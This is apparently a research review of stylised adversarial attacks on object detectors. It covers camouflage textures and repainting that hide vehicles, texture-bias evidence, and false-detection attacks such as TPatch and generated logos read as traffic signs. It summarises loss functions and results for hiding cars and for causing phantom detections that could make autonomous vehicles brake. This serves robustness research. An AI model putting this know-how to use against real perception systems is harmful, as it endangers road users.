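| Patch size ratio (%) | 6.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 40.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 7.7 | 61.5 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 97.1 |

The ratio appears to be the patch's share of the object. The attack mostly fails when the patch covers less than about a tenth of the object, and adding rust beyond 13.5% barely raises the success rate. On the parked car, that much rust would cover a door and perhaps part of a wing. Success rates count individual attacks, and converting them into AP50 requires the confidence scores, so they should not be ranked alongside ACAP's average precision.

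### A texture for the whole vehicle

A flat patch on a car door can't hide the car from a camera on the other side. In *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, Cai, Di and colleagues (2024) instead cover the car's entire body with a texture in the style of a desert or a jungle.

The texture starts as random noise. At each step, a renderer wraps it around a 3D model of the car and draws the car from one of many recorded camera positions. The program pastes the result into a scene from CARLA, a driving simulator, and runs YOLOv3 on it. Because the renderer is differentiable, gradients can pass from YOLOv3's output back through the rendered car to each point of the texture. A Gram-matrix style loss, a smoothness loss and a printability score also shape the texture. Cai and colleagues mix in pixel values from the style image as well, to bring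 the texture's colours closer to the scene. They used 12,500 training images and 3,000 test images. They first had to fix a fault in the dataset, where the rendered car did not quite cover the original one and left black blocks along its outline.

Their adversarial loss includes all three parts of YOLOv3's output, with a weight of 1 for objectness, 0.5 for the class score and 0.05 for the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Because the overlap has so little weight, the attack is in effect optimised mainly to hide objects and only slightly to move their boxes.

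Cai and colleagues trained against YOLOv3 but report no results for it, so the method has no published white-box result. Their digital tests all use five other detectors. On average, these detectors missed 45.5% of the cars they had previously found when the desert texture was applied, 43.8% with the jungle texture, and 51.7% with FCA, an unstylised texture for whole vehicles.

Their other measure, precision at an IoU of 0.5, is poorly suited to hiding attacks because a detector that misses half the cars and boxes the other half correctly still has a precision of 100%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their physical test, where most successful attacks left the car with no box, but it also affects the tables for their digital tests.

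With that reservation, precision gives a rough measure of how the camouflage affects the attack. When Cai and colleagues trained one texture without the style loss, precision under attack was 35.9% on YOLOv5, 42.0% on YOLOv9 and 32.1% on SSD. With the desert texture, which was trained with the style loss, it was 47.6%, 55.2% and 58.7%, or between 12 and 27 points higher. They reasonably describe the style loss as essential to a stealthy texture, but it clearly weakens the attack.

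### Repainting vehicles in photographs

Fang and colleagues report the largest drops in AP50 for a stylised attack. They work on real photographs, without a 3D model. Their network takes the vehicle's lightness channel, its mask and the reference area for the style, and uses them to repaint the vehicle.

The first of the two training stages uses no detector, and Fang and colleagues call it a no-box attack. It runs for 10,000 to 15,000 updates, until the network reliably produces a vehicle in the reference style. The second stage starts from that network, adds the background-label loss and the colour-consistency loss, and runs for another 12,000 to 20,000 updates. It needs white-box access to the detector. Fang and colleagues trained separate networks against Faster R-CNN and ViTDet.

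The detector needs a finished picture, and a diffusion model takes 30 steps to make one. Running all of them for every training update would be very slow, so Fang and colleagues estimate the finished picture in one step. During training, the noisy latent is a known mixture of the clean latent and noise, for example

noisy = 0.8 × clean + 0.6 × noise.

The network predicts the noise, so subtracting 0.6 times the prediction and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of the clean latent. They decode this into an image, paste the vehicle into the original photograph and compute the losses on the result. The better the network's prediction, the closer the estimate is to what the full 30 steps would produce.

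Fang and colleagues choose the reference style in two ways. The image-level strategy copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, so a moving car would need repainting at every stop. The scene-level strategy gives the vehicle the look of something common in the kind of place where it is found, such as water for boats on a lake or trees for cars in a car park.

Fang and colleagues largely automated the scene-level choice. For the aerial images, the vision-language model Moondream describes each picture, and GPT-4o condenses the descriptions into five scene types. Moondream then sorts the pictures into those types and lists the objects in them. Fang and colleagues pick a common object for each type from these lists, such as "house" for residential areas. Stable Diffusion generates a picture containing that object, and a segmentation model cuts out the part that serves as the reference.

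They used two datasets, COCO and LINZ. The COCO subset has 8,965 training and 400 test images containing vehicles, including boats and aeroplanes. LINZ consists of aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand, with 6,011 training and 728 test images. Each LINZ image shows a square of ground only 14 metres wide, at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a car fills a good part of it.

For comparison, they ran AdvCam and Diff-PGD, a later attack on classifiers that adds a diffusion model to the same idea. The table gives AP50 in percent, with the image-level result before the slash and the scene-level result after it.

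| Attack | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, ViTDet | LINZ, Faster R-CNN | LINZ, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| AdvCam, adapted | 64.7 / 66.4 | 70.5 / 68.3 | 90.5 / 88.6 | 84.1 / 80.8 |
| Diff-PGD, adapted | 61.1 / 64.6 | 68.5 / 68.5 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 62.3 / 59.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | 15.0 / 16.6 | 19.2 / 12.5 | 18.3 / 27.5 | 13.7 / 11.1 |

Their attack beats every rival by at least 38.9 points across both detectors, both datasets and both ways of choosing the style, so a lucky setting is unlikely to explain the lead.

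It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the method, because Fang and colleagues adapted the rival attacks themselves. They replaced the classifier losses with their own background-label loss and ran 1,000 optimisation steps per image. AdvCam and Diff-PGD accept only square style references, so Fang and colleagues used a square cut from near the vehicle or from the scene's reference area. For the original AdvCam, Duan and colleagues raised λ until each attack succeeded, but Fang and colleagues don't mention doing this for their adapted version. An AdvCam specialist might have achieved better results with it. I would be surprised if tuning alone could close a 50-point gap on COCO, but nobody has published an independent comparison.

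Fang and colleagues' attack also has the advantage that its network has learned from thousands of vehicles which kinds of repainting the detector handles badly, whereas AdvCam starts from scratch on each image. The attack takes 7 to 8 seconds per image, compared with about 22 for AdvCam and 32 to 34 for Diff-PGD.

On COCO, the repainted vehicles also kept more of their structure. The structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, was about 0.84 to 0.85 for their attack and 0.65 to 0.69 for the other two methods. This matters for a hiding attack because missing a car that has been smeared beyond recognition doesn't reveal a weakness in the detector. On LINZ, all three methods scored about 0.96 to 0.97.

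They also compared their attack with unstylised ones. Against Faster R-CNN on COCO, two noise attacks and two patch attacks left AP50 between 72.5 and 77.7, while the stylised attack lowered it to 15.8 on average. The strongest of the four was pixel noise with a very generous limit of 100 brightness levels. But the patches had to fit inside the object, and at least one of the methods used a single patch for every image in the test set. The stylised attack repainted every visible part of each vehicle with a pattern made for that photograph. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the advantage of a large, tailored change than for the advantage of style.

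Other choices had a moderate effect. Fang and colleagues tried a second set of scene-level references, such as clouds instead of blue sky for aeroplanes. On COCO, AP50 under attack rose from 16.6 to 21.1 for Faster R-CNN and from 12.5 to 20.2 for ViTDet, and the changes on LINZ were smaller. They also replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 3.5 and call the performance comparable. Version 3.5 made image-level attacks on LINZ slightly stronger but scene-level attacks on COCO clearly weaker, with AP50 at 27.9 instead of 16.6 for Faster R-CNN and 29.7 instead of 12.5 for ViTDet.

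The method edits photographs, so its AP50 figures are limited evidence of how well it would hide a real car. It needs accurate masks of the vehicles, which both datasets supply. More seriously, it makes a new pattern for each photograph and does not model the vehicle's far side, its materials or changes of viewpoint. A real car has to use the same paint for every viewing angle. Cai and colleagues' texture is designed to do this, which probably explains some of the gap between their modest results and Fang and colleagues' large ones.

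### Natural looks without a style loss

Many hiding attacks look natural without measuring style. They are easy to mistake for stylised attacks, and counting them as such would overstate the amount of evidence. They differ in what keeps the pattern looking ordinary.

One family of attacks uses an image generator. NAP searches the inputs of a generator trained on real pictures for one whose output, such as a dog, hides the person wearing it from a detector. BadPatch converts a natural image into a diffusion model's noisy latent and optimises that latent. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several more diffusion-based patches, including some that imitate brand logos and some for T-shirts, all built with white-box access. The generator's training keeps the picture plausible, but only while the search stays among inputs that the generator handles well. *AdvART*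 (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) shows NAP runs that drifted into patterns resembling nothing in particular.

AdvART uses no generator and compares the patch with a chosen artwork pixel by pixel. It minimises the product of objectness and the "person" probability for the strongest box, plus a smoothness loss and a similarity loss. Guesmi and colleagues tried two similarity losses, mean squared difference and cosine similarity. Mean squared difference penalises every departure from the artwork's pixel values. Cosine similarity treats each image as a vector and compares only the vectors' directions, so a copy of the artwork at 80% brightness counts as a perfect match.

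The patch made with cosine similarity cut YOLOv4-tiny's mean average precision to 8.81%, compared with 14% for the patch made with squared difference. It also stayed closer to the artwork, with a structural similarity of 0.95 against 0.88. Guesmi and colleagues use the detector's boxes on clean images as ground truth, so mean average precision is 100% before the attack.

Unlike a Gram matrix, AdvART's loss keeps each brushstroke in its place in the artwork, so the attack has to rely on small changes in colour and tone. The low figures show that these changes can be enough to hide objects, at least from the small detector.

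Guesmi and colleagues also list results for patches from other work, all in terms of mean average precision under attack:

| Detector | AdvART | NAP | AdvYOLO (unconstrained look) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.8% | 12.06% | 2.13% |
| YOLOv3 | 15.82% | 34.93% | 22.51% |
| YOLOv4 | 17.7% | 22.63% | 12.89% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.81% | 8.67% | 3.25% |

AdvYOLO, which has no limit on its appearance, is the strongest on three of these four detectors. The table also shows that such figures are hard to compare across papers. AdvYOLO appears to be the same unstylised method that Wei and colleagues list at 25.53% on YOLOv2 with the same photographs, but this table lists it at 2.13%. NAP's training and testing included no random rotations or changes of scale, while AdvART's training included both.

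CNCA, the attack of Lyu and colleagues, generates camouflage from a text prompt. Stable Diffusion normally turns a prompt into a list of numbers and uses them to guide the image it generates. Lyu and colleagues attach extra numbers to the prompt and search for the values that hide the car. Each value must stay between −τ and τ. A larger τ makes the attack stronger, but the texture may stop looking like anything the prompt describes. This limit plays much the same role as λ in AdvCam.

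Lyu and colleagues applied the generated picture as paint to an Audi in CARLA. The flat template for a car's surface normally scatters the panels, which would break up the picture, so they rearranged it to keep neighbouring panels together. With the prompt "colorful camouflage", YOLOv3's AP50 for the car fell from 71.2% to 48.5% on 8,192 test images. ACTIVE, which optimises its pattern directly without a generator, lowered it to 47.3%, so the natural-looking pattern was only 1.2 points less effective in that comparison. Prompts for natural objects gave attacks about 3 points weaker than abstract prompts did.

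CNCA's comparison with other textures also gives some reason to doubt Cai and colleagues' comparison. Lyu and colleagues used the official textures and found ACTIVE considerably stronger than FCA, while Cai and colleagues found the reverse. Cai and colleagues had no published texture for ACTIVE, so they reconstructed it from pictures of the painted car, which can easily lose the details that made the pattern work. The two teams also used different measures. Either way, the lead of Cai and colleagues' attack over ACTIVE is weak evidence. Its loss to FCA is more believable because they did have FCA's texture.

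*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) comes closest to ordinary military camouflage. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into straight-edged cells by assigning every point to the nearest of a set of scattered seeds. The colours come from a fixed palette, such as "Sahara" or "Forest Spring", and the attack optimises only the positions of the seeds. In a control test, the detector easily found people wearing random mosaics in the same palette, but its performance broke down when they wore the optimised ones. Moving the seeds also changes the sizes of the cells, so the amount of each colour varies slightly. Still, this is good evidence that an attacker can hide a person mainly by rearranging a few ordinary colours, and a Gram matrix leaves that arrangement free.

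In the patch experiment, the Sahara palette had the strongest adversarial effect, although its colours vary the least, so an attack with dull colours is not necessarily weak. This result does not fit the pattern that Wei and colleagues saw in their art styles.

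## How much of the effect comes from style alone

A rusty paint job might hide a car just because it looks rusty, either because few cars in the detector's training photographs looked like that or because the car blends into the dead leaves behind it. Alternatively, the adversarial loss may have arranged the rust into a pattern that lowers this particular detector's score. If rust alone is enough, an attacker doesn't need a detector to design the paint job, and ordinary wear could hide cars by accident. If the pattern is what hides the car, the same amount of rust in random places should leave it visible.

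Separating these explanations requires repainting objects without an adversarial loss and counting how many the detector still finds. Fang and colleagues did this with whole vehicles, and Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with patches. Their results differ, and older work on how networks use texture helps explain why.

### Texture bias in image classifiers

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to identify these images by texture, while people tended to identify them by shape.

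*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score for this test:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a network names the shape in 5 of 100 pictures, the texture in 15 and something else in 80, its shape bias is 25%. But someone trying to hide an object cares about the 95 pictures in which the network failed to name the shape.

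The test's design also has flaws. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the clock texture contained pieces of clock outlines and covered the sky as well as the aeroplane. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture outside the object raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

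Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the shuffle, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as a wheel or a wing.

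This is a good reason to drop the simple claim that networks use only texture, but it is weaker evidence about rust. By the study's own measure, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, and it did not replace what it removed with a misleading texture. A network could recognise a smooth car and still fail on a car that looks like a hedge. Conflicting textures still influence current networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders favoured texture over shape, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape.

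All of these experiments used classifiers, and a change that helps a classifier ignore texture may do little for a detector. In *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021) built a Faster R-CNN on the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised pictures, but it was not significantly better at finding people in artworks.

### Unfamiliar textures and detectors

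In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) reported the most direct early test on detectors. They applied style transfer, without an adversarial loss, inside the outline of each object in COCO's validation photographs and left the background unchanged. They then ran RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN on the resulting images.

Confidence fell for objects of every size, and most sharply for large ones. The fit of the bounding boxes improved slightly, possibly because the stylised objects had sharper edges. The difference between large and small objects agrees with Cao and Johnson's results from generating images to maximise a detector's score. In those images, small objects had clear outlines and plausible surroundings, while large ones appeared as disconnected parts and textures. Repainting a car should therefore reduce confidence more when the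 car fills the frame than when it is far away. The reported changes in confidence are averages, though, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would still leave the car detected at most thresholds.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) tested the effect of keeping an object's texture while damaging its shape. After three random swaps of patches within an object, the detector usually made the same prediction with similar confidence. For example, it still mistook a shark for an aeroplane. Three swaps are much milder than shuffling all 36 tiles of a picture, which probably explains some of the contrast with Burgert and colleagues' classifiers.

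Detectors do worse on pictures in an unfamiliar style even when nobody is attacking them. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents 6,782 sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handicrafts and bad-weather photographs of the objects in COCO. By COCO's main measure, a standard Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on the new set, ranging from 25.1 for bad weather to 9.8 for sketches. These pictures differ from ordinary photographs in more than texture. A cartoon car also has odd proportions and sits in a cartoon street, so the drop does not measure the effect of repainting alone.

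The strongest detectors no longer show this drop. A detector built on the frozen features of *DINOv3* (2025), a vision model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues had already warned that large models may do well on COCO-O because they were trained on similar pictures. If so, the result supports the idea that unfamiliarity caused the drop. It doesn't show that these detectors would also find a car painted to match a hedge, since nobody drew the cartoons in COCO-O to blend into their surroundings.

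### Repainting vehicles without the adversarial loss

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of style by stopping after the no-box stage of training. The table gives AP50 in percent. The number before each slash is for the image-level style, which is copied from the vehicle's surroundings, and the number after it is for the scene-level style.

| | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, ViTDet | LINZ, Faster R-CNN | LINZ, ViTDet |
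|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Style only | 67.2 / 65.1 | 73.6 / 72.1 | 92.4 / 77.2 | 85.2 / 52.9 |
| Full attack | 15.0 / 16.6 | 19.2 / 12.5 | 18.3 / 27.5 | 13.7 / 11.1 |

The full-attack figures come from the paper's main results because the appendix's ablation table appears to list them under the wrong datasets. The table seems to list the style-only figures under the right datasets, since 92.4 could hardly be a score for COCO, where Faster R-CNN scores 85.6 on untouched photographs. The appendix also reverses the two full-attack figures for Faster R-CNN on LINZ, so the order of 92.4 and 77.2 is a little less certain than the rest.

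On COCO, style alone lowers AP50 by 18 to 21 points, or 24% to 30% of the drop under the full attack. On LINZ, the share ranges from 7% to 52%. Style alone therefore works as a no-box attack, but in most of these settings the detector still finds most of the vehicles until the adversarial loss is added.

The cleanest comparison is the scene-level one on COCO, where Fang and colleagues kept the weights of the structure and style losses the same in both stages. AP50 fell from 65.1 to 16.6 for Faster R-CNN and from 72.1 to 12.5 for ViTDet. In the other settings, they also changed some of the loss weights. The full attack had at least 12,000 extra training updates in every setting, and they did not train a style-only network for equally long. Longer training could explain some of the 50-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

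These percentages don't show how much each loss contributes to the effect, because working that out would also require AP50 for an attack with the adversarial loss and no style loss. Fang and colleagues trained such a version and report that it gave all vehicles a similar, unnatural look, but they give no AP50 for it. The two effects may well reinforce each other, because once style has lowered a car's confidence score close to the detection threshold, a small adversarial change is enough to make the detector miss it.

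The experiment also doesn't isolate the texture completely, because the diffusion model redraws the vehicle and may lose details that the detector uses. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026), which tests models that label every pixel, checked for this effect by having the diffusion model reconstruct each picture without any edit. Reconstruction lowered the models' performance much less than the edits did. Fang and colleagues have no such control, but this result suggests that redrawing is probably a minor factor in their experiment too.

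#### Blending in or standing out

Scene-level repainting produced a lower AP50 than image-level repainting in all four comparisons, narrowly on COCO and by 15 and 32 points on LINZ. This is weak evidence that repainted vehicles escaped detection because they looked unfamiliar rather than because they blended in. Blending should work better at the image level, which copies the ground right next to the vehicle, whereas the scene-level version may give a car in a car park the look of a tree. The evidence is weak because the image-level vehicles may have changed less. Fang and colleagues say that style transfer is harder at the image level, where every photograph has its own reference.

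The aerial results are harder to interpret. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers for aerial and satellite images rely more on texture than classifiers for ordinary photographs, which fits ViTDet's fall to 52.9 but not Faster R-CNN's 92.4. However, their classifiers sorted whole scenes, such as fields and residential areas, where texture is much of what defines the class, whereas a car seen from above still has a distinctive outline.

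ViTDet's results also suggest that one kind of robustness doesn't reliably predict another. Of the detectors that Mao and colleagues tested without extra training data, the largest ViTDet did best on COCO-O relative to its ordinary score. But against repainted vehicles, ViTDet lost almost as many points as Faster R-CNN on COCO and about twice as many on LINZ.

#### Comparison with optimised attacks

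On COCO, style transfer without any adversarial loss did nearly as well as the version of AdvCam that Fang and colleagues adapted to detectors. AdvCam lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 64.7 at the image level and 66.4 at the scene level, while style alone lowered it to 67.2 and 65.1. Against ViTDet, AdvCam beat style alone by 3 to 4 points. On LINZ, scene-level style alone beat AdvCam by 11 points against Faster R-CNN and by 28 against ViTDet.

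The comparison shows that a drop of 20 points is evidence of a successful optimised pattern only if the same repaint without optimisation causes a clearly smaller drop. It does not show that AdvCam's adversarial loss has no effect, because the two methods repaint vehicles differently and Fang and colleagues did not run AdvCam without that loss. AdvCam's result may also reflect weak tuning or the damage it did to the vehicles' shapes.

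Repainting alone also reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO to about 66, averaged over the two ways of choosing the style, which is lower than under any of the four optimised noise and patch attacks in the same paper.

### Controls for patches

For patches on people, style seems to contribute much less. Wei and colleagues compared ACAP with a patch of random noise and with the plain cartoon they made it from. They optimised ACAP against YOLOv2, then tested all three patches on other detectors. The figures are average precision for people, in percent.

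| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.6 | 85.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 95.9 |
| Plain cartoon | 89.9 | 81.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| ACAP | 45.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 88.3 |

The plain cartoon lowers YOLOv2's performance by about 5 points more than random noise does. ACAP differs from the plain cartoon in both art style and adversarial pattern, and there is no cartoon in ACAP's style made without adversarial loss to separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues did test an adversarial-loss weight of zero on two patches, but they published the results only as curves.

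Results on the other detectors partly make up for the missing control. If the art style confused detectors, ACAP should beat the plain cartoon by a similar margin on all of them. The margin is 44 points on YOLOv2 and 39 on YOLOv3-tiny, but only 4 to 8 on the other three. The simplest explanation is that style accounts for a few points at most and the rest comes from a pattern that works on YOLOv2 and its close relative YOLOv3-tiny. These two detectors could also be unusually sensitive to art, and only the missing control could rule that out.

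In the Voronoi camouflage experiment described earlier, random mosaics also did not hide people, while optimised mosaics in the same colours did. An unfamiliar texture has far more opportunity to disrupt detection on a repainted car, where it covers the whole original surface, than on a chest patch, which leaves a person's head, arms and legs unchanged.

### Colour and the strength of a style

Art style affects ACAP's strength more than the choice of cartoon does. Changing the style moves average precision by up to 32 points, while changing the cartoon within a style moves it by 2 points for "Color" and by at most 14, for "Feathers". Because all thirty patches used an adversarial loss, the gaps between styles reflect how well each style accommodates an adversarial pattern. They do not show which style would hide a person without the adversarial loss.

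Wei and colleagues link two colour measures to strong attacks, and saturation is the poorer predictor. Its rank correlation with attack strength is 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with only five styles. They also list "Starry Night" as an example of a less saturated style, although it is the most saturated of the five.

Ranking the five styles by colourfulness gives exactly the same order as ranking them by effect, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The match is less persuasive because Wei and colleagues chose the measure after seeing the results, and because the styles also differ in brushwork, contrast and the size of their shapes.

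Wei and colleagues go further and suggest that colour may matter more than structure in a patch. The segmentation benchmark gives some reason to doubt this, because models did worse when objects' material changed than when only their colour did. Average IoU was 60.0% for material changes and 80.5% for colour changes on one dataset, and 39.2% and 41.9% on another. Those edits covered whole objects and used no adversarial loss, so the result may not apply to patches. A fairer test of the colour claim would recolour one style image several times, keep its brushstrokes the same and tune the adversarial weight separately for each version.

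## Making a detector report objects that are not there

An attacker can also cause a false detection, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there, such as a second car on the empty tarmac beside a parked one. In a stylised version of this attack, the attacker would paint what look like oil stains on the tarmac, and the detector would report a car there.

Detecting an object that isn't there is a different error from mislabeling a real one. If the detector calls a parked car a boat, a vehicle that steers around the box still avoids the car. A false detection can make a vehicle brake when nothing is there. AP50 counts both errors as false positives, so a rise in false positives doesn't show which error an attack caused.

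In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) also require that the altered object look to a person like something ordinary that belongs to none of the detector's classes. This rules out a life-size photograph of a car on a billboard, which would fool the detector only because it shows a car.

### The loss for a false detection

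The attacker has to raise the numbers that a hiding attack pushes down. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, use a hiding loss like CNCA's, but without the IoU factor. To create objects on detectors with an objectness score, they use

creating loss = −log(objectness × class probability) + ζ × box loss

Suppose a candidate box on the empty tarmac has an objectness of 0.02 and a "car" probability of 0.1. Its score is 0.002 and the creating loss, leaving out the box term, is 6.2. If the attack raises both values to 0.9, the score becomes 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.2. Raising only the objectness to 0.9 would give a score of 0.09, too low to pass most confidence thresholds. The box loss, with weight ζ, pulls the predicted box onto the altered area. A hiding attack does not need this loss because its goal is for the detector to report no box.

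To make Faster R-CNN report a car on an empty patch of tarmac, an attack must get the region proposal stage to propose that patch and the second stage to score "car" above "background". Kotuliak and colleagues don't know in advance which proposal will cover their altered object, so they add up −log(probability of the chosen class) over all the proposals. They note that the detector may then report several objects in the same place, which strengthens the attack.

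NMS is less of an obstacle than the threshold. On empty tarmac, no real car's box overlaps the false ones, so NMS removes the duplicates and keeps the highest-scoring false box. If a false box largely overlapped the parked car, NMS could remove it and keep the real box.

### One surviving box

To make a detector report a car on bare tarmac, the attacker has to supply all the evidence through the altered area, because the tarmac has no wheels, windows or outline to detect. In one respect this seems easier than hiding a real car, since the attacker needs only one box to survive, whereas hiding a car means suppressing every box on it.

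Hiding an object without touching it poses the opposite problem, because the object's features are still there. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) places a pattern beside a stop sign to lower the score of the detector's top "stop sign" box. The paper describes the sign's intact features as the biggest difficulty, so it adds a loss that pulls the detector's internal features towards those of the same picture with the sign greyed out.

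Location also matters more in a detector than in a classifier. Zhu and colleagues explain that a classifier pools features from the whole image, so a patch anywhere can influence its output, whereas a detector predicts each object from a limited neighbourhood. They therefore align the false object with the patch.

### TPatch

TPatch is the false-detection attack that borrows most directly from style transfer. It is a printed patch that has no effect until an attacker aims ultrasound at the camera. The sound disturbs the motion sensor that the camera uses for image stabilisation, and the resulting blur activates the patch. Zhu and colleagues train the patch on blurred images with the creating loss and on unblurred images with the hiding loss, so that other vehicles do not detect it. In their main scenario, one targeted vehicle detects a stop sign that isn't there and brakes hard.

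TPatch disguises its patch with a content loss that uses a cartoon or painting as its reference. The content loss keeps the picture's outlines, which a loss on raw pixels tended to wash out, and leaves more freedom in colour and texture. TPatch has no style loss, however, so it is not strictly a stylised attack. Zhu and colleagues compare the two disguises by eye and concede that an alert person may still notice the patch.

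They tested creating and hiding attacks on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Test | Hiding | Creating |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, patch built on the detector under attack | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Road, patch built on the detector under attack | 100.0 | 86.4 |
| Road, patch built on another detector | 98.3 | 64.2 |

The simulation used a stricter test than most patches face. An attack succeeded only if the patch produced a false box when blurred but had no effect when sharp, and the box had to overlap the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. With patches of 48 by 48 pixels, "car" was the easiest class to create. Patch size strongly affected the success rate, and against YOLOv5 the rate jumped at 32 and again at 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues link these jumps to the three scales at which YOLOv5 detects objects.

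The road tests used a more lenient measure of success. A small autonomous vehicle drove towards a 60-centimetre board at 5 km/h while a phone on the front recorded about 300 frames. The success rate covers only the best 150 consecutive frames, so it leaves out about half the drive, where the attack did worse. Only three printed patches created objects, one for each detector.

Hiding patches worked almost as well on detectors they were not built for, while creating patches lost about a quarter of their success. A creating patch built on Faster R-CNN succeeded only 20.0% of the time against YOLOv5, although one built on YOLOv3 reached 92.7% against Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a hiding patch covers features of the stop sign that every detector relies on. Blur alone hid an uncovered sign in only 3.3% of frames, so the patch clearly matters, but a plain sticker of the same size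 would be a better control. A creating patch has to contain a pattern that the particular detector mistakes for a stop sign, because covering an object does not help it.

### Wood and logos read as signs

AdvCam, the stylised attack on classifiers, comes close to a false detection in one physical test. Duan and colleagues used a VGG-19 classifier to make a wood texture that blends into tree bark but is classified as "street sign". They printed it on ordinary paper, photographed it from various angles and distances, and tested it on a separately trained VGG-19. In the same scene, pixel noise needed changes of up to 128 brightness levels to work, which made it far more conspicuous than the bark.

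This test combines a style loss with an object that isn't there, but it uses a classifier, which has to give every picture one of its labels, and no label means "nothing here". A detector would first have to identify the bark as a part of the scene that contains an object. Duan and colleagues show successful examples of the wood texture but don't give a success rate for it.

*DPatch* (2018) reports that a well-known patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" doesn't fool the detector Faster R-CNN, because the detector examines so many regions. The paper's own patch, trained against detectors, can be as small as 40 by 40 pixels and makes the detector report the patch and miss the real objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes preliminary results with printed stickers that a detector also mistook for objects. Neither attack imitates a natural style.

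Kotuliak and colleagues produced more natural-looking objects and tested them on detectors. They used an existing image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel logo, and searched for numbers that produce a logo the detector identifies as a traffic sign. Logos on vans and shopfronts attract no suspicion in traffic.

As with NAP, the search has to stay among inputs that the generator handles well, here numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kotuliak and colleagues therefore penalise lists with a different mean *μ* or standard deviation *σ*:

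penalty = log(1/*σ*) + (*σ*² + *μ*²)/2 − ½

The penalty is zero when *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1, and it rises to 0.81 if *σ* doubles. Without it, the logos looked artificial. The penalty serves the same purpose as a style loss in other attacks, but it doesn't compare the logo with any reference image.

They attacked three traffic-sign detectors, two versions of Faster R-CNN and one SSD. A search succeeded if the detector's confidence in the chosen type of sign passed 0.9 five times in a row within 2,000 steps. This happened in 67% and 76% of searches against the Faster R-CNN versions, but in only 5% against SSD. An attacker can repeat a failed search, so these percentages reflect how much searching an attack takes more than how dangerous it is. Finished logos made for one Faster R-CNN version also fooled the other 51% to 64% of the time. When SSD was the source or the target, logos transferred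 17% to 39% of the time.

The physical test used nine logos, printed at 20 by 20 centimetres and photographed from six positions. Three logos were designed to fool each detector, which gave each one 18 chances to report a false sign. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the published scores give 16 false signs for one Faster R-CNN, 18 for the other and 5 for SSD. None of the detectors reported a sign for either of two ordinary logos from any position. This control is small, but it suggests that the detectors don't mistake every logo for a sign.

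This is good evidence that a natural-looking object can cause false detections in a camera image. It is weaker evidence about style, because logos and traffic signs have much in common. Both have large areas of flat colour with sharp edges, which rust, bark and oil stains lack. Kotuliak and colleagues think these features are why their logos remain effective when size and brightness change.

### Unstylised noise

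Pixel noise can also produce false detections, though experiments with it show that they are hard to count. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian et al., 2019) adds faint noise to a few small areas of background. Its false-positive loss considers only candidate boxes that touch no real object and overlap an altered area with an IoU above 0.1. For each of these boxes, the loss raises the score of the object class that already scores highest, such as "television" for a patch of wall that looks slightly like one, because that class needs the least change to be detected.

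Across eight one-stage detectors, this loss alone cut mean average precision on COCO from an average of 49.1 to 30.7. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. When Li and colleagues instead targeted false detections of "person", the average fell only to 45.1. They conclude that choosing the class makes the attack harder.

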